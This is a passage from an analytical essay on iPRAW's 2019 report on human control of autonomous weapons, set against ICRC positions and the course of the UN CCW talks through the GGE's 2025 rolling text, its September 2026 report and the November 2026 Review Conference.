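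The panel recognized this, having worked with the targeting cycle from the start. iPRAW told the GGE that its concept could be extended from a single operator or commander to "distributed authority". But distributing control among more people does not solve the problem of an early decision. The staff behind the pilot know which building the bomb will hit, while the staff behind a weapon that searches for six hours may know only what kind of object it will hit, and adding analysts does not tell them which one. CNA's emphasis on outcomes has a similar gap, because a low error rate, though valuable, does not show that anyone weighed the civilian harm of a particular attack against its military advantage.

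In 2025 the philosopher Nathan Wood argued that limits set before an attack can be enough without live oversight. The 30-second search supports this view, because an operator watching it would have almost no time to notice a civilian vehicle, let alone stop the submunition, and the short search already keeps the risk low. If iPRAW's requirement of control during the attack applies even here, it would rule out a shell that is easier to use lawfully than many weapons with a live video feed.

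However, limits protect civilians only while the assumptions behind them hold. In the six-hour search, the commander's assumption fails early, and without oversight nobody finds out. The ICRC adds that instructions issued in advance are not sufficient precautions on their own, because the duty to cancel or suspend an attack continues while it is under way. Wood's position is therefore convincing for brief attacks in places that armed forces know well, but less so for longer attacks or those with more civilians nearby. iPRAW could accommodate it by stating explicitly that very tight limits may sometimes replace intervention.

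### The ICRC's stricter reading

The ICRC's 2025 paper and its 2026 update derive more requirements from the law of armed conflict than the iPRAW report does. In the ICRC's view, whoever activates an autonomous weapon must make sure that every possible strike will be lawful throughout the area and period in which it operates, allowing for all reasonably foreseeable changes. The ICRC thinks this is possible only under strict constraints that keep the number of potential outcomes small.

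The type of target is one such constraint. The ICRC would allow autonomous weapons to attack only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, warships and military radars, because the legal status of these objects rarely changes between activation and strike. A civilian truck carrying soldiers to the front is a lawful target only while it does so, and similar trucks may be carrying fleeing civilians. The status of people is even harder to judge, because a soldier laying down a rifle to surrender may look to a sensor much like one raising it to fire. States also disagree on whether a white flag means surrender or a wish to negotiate.

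The ICRC also says that firing a weapon whose effects nobody can sufficiently predict or explain is "tantamount to blind firing". It considers weapons that change through machine learning after activation likely to be indiscriminate by nature, which would make the weapons themselves unlawful. The ICRC's position goes further than the panel's demand that operators be able to see why a system produced an outcome.

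The report treats proportionality similarly. Some states assess military advantage across an attack as a whole, so one valuable strike could compensate for several harmful ones. The ICRC accepts this only when the strikes belong together, for example when loitering munitions destroy the radars of a single air-defence system. Otherwise, the commander has to weigh each strike separately.

On intervention, by contrast, the ICRC's position appears less strict than iPRAW's minimum requirements. The ICRC wants users to be able to monitor a weapon and deactivate it in time, but it allows a weapon without this ability to have an effective self-destruction or self-neutralisation mechanism instead, along with a backup that deactivates the weapon. Such mechanisms do not by themselves fulfil the duty to take precautions. Because it allows them, the ICRC relies mainly on limits set before activation,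 whereas iPRAW relies more on a person monitoring the weapon afterwards.

The ICRC acknowledges that states disagree about which of these limits already follow from IHL, which is one reason it wants a new treaty. The same disagreement weakens iPRAW's derivation of human control from IHL. IHL supports requiring commanders to know enough to judge an attack and to do what they can to stop an unlawful one, but a rule that every autonomous weapon must allow someone to intervene until it strikes would require new law.

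## Did the report influence the UN talks?

The report probably had a little influence, mostly through people who already knew iPRAW's work. Strong evidence of influence would be a government or GGE document that cited *Focus on Human Control*, a negotiated text that adopted its wording, or a state that changed its position because of it. Similar language is much weaker evidence, because the ICRC, ICRAC, Article 36 and several governments were also writing about human control for the same meetings in 2019, and anyone who asks what an operator needs will eventually conclude that they need information and a way to stop the weapon.

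### The two GGE sessions of 2019

The clearest public acknowledgement of iPRAW predates this report. In March 2019 Peter Asaro, speaking for ICRAC, told the GGE that terms such as "in-the-loop" and "on-the-loop" were too crude, and welcomed the distinction between control by design and control in use in "the IPRAW report". *Focus on Human Control* appeared five months later, so Asaro must have meant one of the panel's 2018 reports. ICRAC also had a tie to iPRAW, since Frank Sauer belonged to both groups.

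ICRAC used the distinction between control in use and control by design differently from iPRAW. Asaro tied control in use to the rules on targeting, and control by design to the law on weapons themselves. He concluded that, under control by design, designers must make weapons incapable of operating without meaningful human control. A gun with a good display and an abort switch would fail this test if it also had a mode that bypassed both. iPRAW's approach is more lenient, as its staff showed by accepting the MANTIS air defence system.

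Asaro then proposed three conditions for every attack: a commander or operator must have full awareness of the target area, think actively about the target with enough time to deliberate, and be able to abort quickly. Two of these conditions closely resemble the report's situational understanding and intervention. But Asaro said he had made these points before, and ICRAC had long been interested in the psychology of supervision, so the resemblance is not a sign that he borrowed from the report.

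iPRAW's own statement to the GGE has no date, but it very likely belongs to the March session too. The GGE met from 25 to 29 March and again on 20 and 21 August. The panel's speaker mentioned terms that delegates had used over "the past few days", which suits a five-day meeting better than a two-day one, and described the panel's work as covering two years, which was its exact age in March. If this is right, delegates had heard the core of the framework months before the report came out. What the report could still add was mainly the legal argument, including the question of when an attack begins.

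In August the GGE added an eleventh guiding principle to the ten it had agreed in 2018. It concerns human-machine interaction, which "may take various forms" at different stages of a weapon's life and should ensure compliance with international law. How much interaction a weapon needs depends on factors such as the operational context and the weapon's capabilities.

iPRAW could have agreed with almost all of this. However, the principle does not contain the word "control", and it sets no minimum. A state can follow it without giving any operator the ability to understand the situation or intervene. In its report on the session, the GGE noted that the type and degree of interaction, including control and judgement, still needed clarification.

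The emphasis on context is not evidence of iPRAW's influence either. In a working paper for the GGE in August 2018, the United States had already rejected a "fixed, one-size-fits-all level of human judgment", a year before the panel's remark about "one-size-of-control-fits-all". If either borrowed the phrase, it was more likely the panel, but the expression is common enough that both could have come up with it independently.

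### Who took up the report in 2020 and 2021?

Dahlmann presented the report's argument at the Rio seminar in February 2020. This brought the framework to Brazil's government, which later became important in the talks. A Brazilian ambassador, Flávio Damico, chaired the GGE in 2022 and 2023. Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026) reports that in September 2025 Brazil spoke for 42 countries that were ready to negotiate on the basis of the chair's draft. But the seminar included many speakers with different proposals, and Brazil's later support for negotiations does not depend on iPRAW's account of control.

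Sauer, a member of the panel, cited the report in his article in the *International Review of the Red Cross*, a journal that many IHL lawyers read. The citation shows that the panel was good at circulating its work, but it is much weaker evidence that anyone outside the panel found the report persuasive.

In June 2020, SIPRI and the ICRC published *Limits on Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, which offered delegates an alternative to iPRAW's way of dividing up the subject. The report distinguishes controls on the weapon's parameters of use, controls on the environment, and controls through human-machine interaction. Almost everything in iPRAW's scheme falls into the third category. Under the SIPRI and ICRC scheme, fencing off an area to keep civilians out is a control on the environment. The fence protects civilians, but it does not help an operator see what the weapon is doing or stop it.

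SIPRI and the ICRC may well have influenced iPRAW, rather than the reverse. The three factors that Dahlmann and her colleagues named in 2021 are nearly the same as those on the SIPRI and ICRC list, and they match the 2019 report's four parts only loosely.

In the same year iPRAW published *Building Blocks for a Regulation on LAWS and Human Control*, with updated recommendations to the GGE. The main change was that *Building Blocks* addresses what states should put into a regulation, whereas *Focus on Human Control* analyses what control requires. The timing was poor because the GGE failed to agree on a report that year. iPRAW expected to finish its work in June 2022, about two years before the chair began to circulate the draft that states eventually agreed on.

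### How does the GGE's draft compare with the report?

From 2022 more states favoured a combination of prohibitions and regulation. Seven European states, including France and Germany, proposed outlawing weapons that operate completely outside human control and a responsible chain of command, and regulating the rest. The weapons they wanted to outlaw resemble those iPRAW called "LAWS", which lack sufficient human control. Germany had paid for the panel, and if the panel changed any government's position, it was most plausibly Germany's. But Germany already supported human control before August 2019, and the ICRC had recommended its own mixture of prohibitions and limits in 2021, so Germany could have reached its position without iPRAW.

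In 2023 states asked the GGE to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument", without deciding whether the instrument would be legally binding. The chair, Robert in den Bosch of the Netherlands, turned proposals into a rolling text and revised it after each round of talks. According to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*, the November 2024 version prohibited using LAWS without context-appropriate human control and judgement. The 18 December version of the GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025) no longer contains that prohibition. It calls such judgement and control "needed" for compliance with international law and lists measures that states "should" take to ensure them.

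The December version is the most useful to compare with iPRAW's four requirements because it is detailed and was written before the final session's cuts.

| iPRAW's requirement | Nearest clauses in the December 2025 text | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| **Understanding, by design** | States should provide "understandable human-machine interfaces". | A way for operators to see why the weapon produced a particular outcome |
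| **Understanding, in use** | A human assesses the legal obligations, and operators learn the weapon's capabilities and limitations. | A duty to keep watching the surroundings after activation |
| **Intervention, by design** | People can deactivate the weapon in time "and/or" it can destroy or disable itself. | A guarantee that someone can stop the weapon |
| **Intervention, in use** | The weapon operates under a responsible chain of command and cannot significantly change its mission parameters without human intervention. | A duty to review the legal assessment before the weapon engages |

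The "and/or" matters most. A loitering munition that nobody can recall but that destroys itself after thirty minutes would satisfy the clause on deactivation while failing iPRAW's requirement of an option to intervene.

The draft is much more specific about limits that people set in advance. These include limits on the types of targets, the duration and area of the operation, and the number of engagements. The draft would also confine the weapon to a defined perimeter and to military objects. This is essentially boxed autonomy, the weakest control on the panel's 2018 scale. These clauses are closer to the work of SIPRI and the ICRC than to iPRAW's. The draft also calls for states to reduce automation bias, which iPRAW's four requirements do not explicitly cover.

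The rolling text and the iPRAW report define "LAWS" differently. In the rolling text, the term covers any weapon system that can identify, select and engage a target without an operator intervening in those tasks, and states have to keep such systems under control. For iPRAW, a system under sufficient control is not a LAWS. The GGE therefore went back to defining the weapon by what it does, which the panel had advised against in 2019, and added control as a separate requirement.

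The December text uses none of the panel's distinctive terms ("situational understanding", "control by design", "control in use"). Like the report, it applies its requirements to both design and use, and it makes control depend on context. But the eleventh guiding principle had already covered the weapon's life cycle and its operational context, so the drafters could have taken both ideas from the GGE's earlier work.

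### Judgement or control?

Delegations spent part of the September 2025 session arguing about what "context-appropriate human judgment and control" means, as Reaching Critical Will's *Group of Governmental Experts on autonomous weapons digs into details of elements* (2025) reports. Some states want to emphasize judgment. US policy has required "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force" since 2012, and in its 2018 paper the United States argued that what matters is whether a weapon does what its users intend. For example, a pilot who fires a homing missile gives up control over its flight, but the missile is more likely to hit the intended aircraft than one steered by hand.

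This is a good argument against treating control as valuable for its own sake. It works less well when the facts change after launch, because good judgement is then useless unless people can act on it. iPRAW's two elements fit this dispute, since people need situational understanding for judgement and intervention for control. A text that is firm about judgement but vague about control keeps only the first element.

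The word "control" does not cleanly divide supporters of new rules from opponents. In September 2026, Russia called human control an important element in ensuring compliance with IHL, according to the automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. Russia added that states should decide the forms and methods of control for themselves, and it saw no convincing case for new restrictions. In the GGE's closing statements, which the United Nations also transcribed, Turkey similarly said that references to control and human judgement set no legal standards beyond existing IHL and do not require constant direct control in every phase of use.

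iPRAW's reliance on context gives such governments something to work with, because the panel also wanted states to specify control case by case. They part company over who checks the result. The panel thought that national weapon reviews alone were not enough.

Austria wants a binding rule partly for this reason. It told the same meeting that humans must always remain in control, and that many different national interpretations could undermine international law. In its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026), the ICRC asked states to keep both the general requirement of human judgement and control, then in paragraph 36 of the draft report, and the practical measures below it. Human Rights Watch (2026) also urged states to keep paragraph 36. An agreement in which every government accepts "control" changes very little if none has to show that an operator can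 stop the weapon.

### What the GGE adopted in September 2026

The GGE adopted its report by consensus on 4 September, after thirty days of formal meetings over three years. In den Bosch told delegates that the report requires control and human judgement and specifies how people exercise them. The United States particularly praised these paragraphs. Austria complained that a few delegations had made fundamental changes at the last minute and that important paragraphs had disappeared. Panama said the report lacked practical guidance on how to apply human judgement and control. France said it still lacked, among other things, limits on a system's ability to modify its own mission parameters, although the December draft had included such a limit.

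The wording also changed slightly. The December draft has "human judgement and control", where "human" naturally applies to both nouns. The United States, Turkey and In den Bosch spoke of "control and human judgment", which, read literally, leaves open who or what exercises the control. Italy explained that people can exercise judgement and control "directly or indirectly". If limits set before launch count as indirect control, a weapon that nobody can stop may still comply, and the draft would no longer include iPRAW's requirement of intervention during use.

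The new characterisation of LAWS creates another difficulty for control by design because it covers a combination of weapons and technological components "operating together", whereas earlier drafts required the components to be functionally integrated. In *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (EJIL: Talk!, 2026), Aurel Sari points out that in a network of sensors and weapons, the part that finds the target and the part that attacks it may change from one engagement to the next. iPRAW assumed that somebody designs the weapon and its interface as a whole. In such a network, the operator's information may depend on components that different teams built for other purposes, so it is unclear who would be responsible for control by design.

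Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) found that the report from the talks did not fully reflect their progress but provided a sufficient foundation for negotiating a treaty. The chair and the delegations deserve most of the credit for getting that far. The cuts also make any influence from the 2019 iPRAW report harder to detect, because they appear to have removed practical guidance, where iPRAW had the most to offer.

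### The Review Conference of November 2026

The Seventh Review Conference, which opened in Geneva on 16 November, had to decide what to do with the GGE's elements. Elmer Schialer of Peru, who chaired the relevant committee, had proposed fifteen days of negotiations a year in 2027 and 2028, ending with a draft protocol. Løvold (2026), in *AI weapons treaty talks to conclude by 2028, CCW committee chair proposes*, reports that seven countries wanted a draft a year earlier. A protocol would have offered a clear way to make human control a binding legal requirement.

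The conference could act only by consensus, and the proposal was weakened during the week. *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the last night. Løvold works for Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty, and openly criticises both countries. By Friday the protocol had become a "framework protocol", and after further concessions it was an instrument with binding and non-binding elements. At around 2:00 on Saturday, 21 November, under the draft text, states would still negotiate an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to that phrase and to "negotiate". By 3:30 both had been removed, and states agreed to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument".

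Governments and campaigners disagreed about how significant this was. The Swiss foreign ministry called it a significant step forward because states now have a mandate to begin drafting (statement reproduced in Ziegler, 2026, *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*). ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report, described a softened agreement to continue discussions for two more years, without a commitment to binding rules. Both descriptions are fair. The GGE's mandate has changed from formulating elements to producing an instrument by 2028, but states could fulfil the new mandate with non-binding guidance on control and human judgement.
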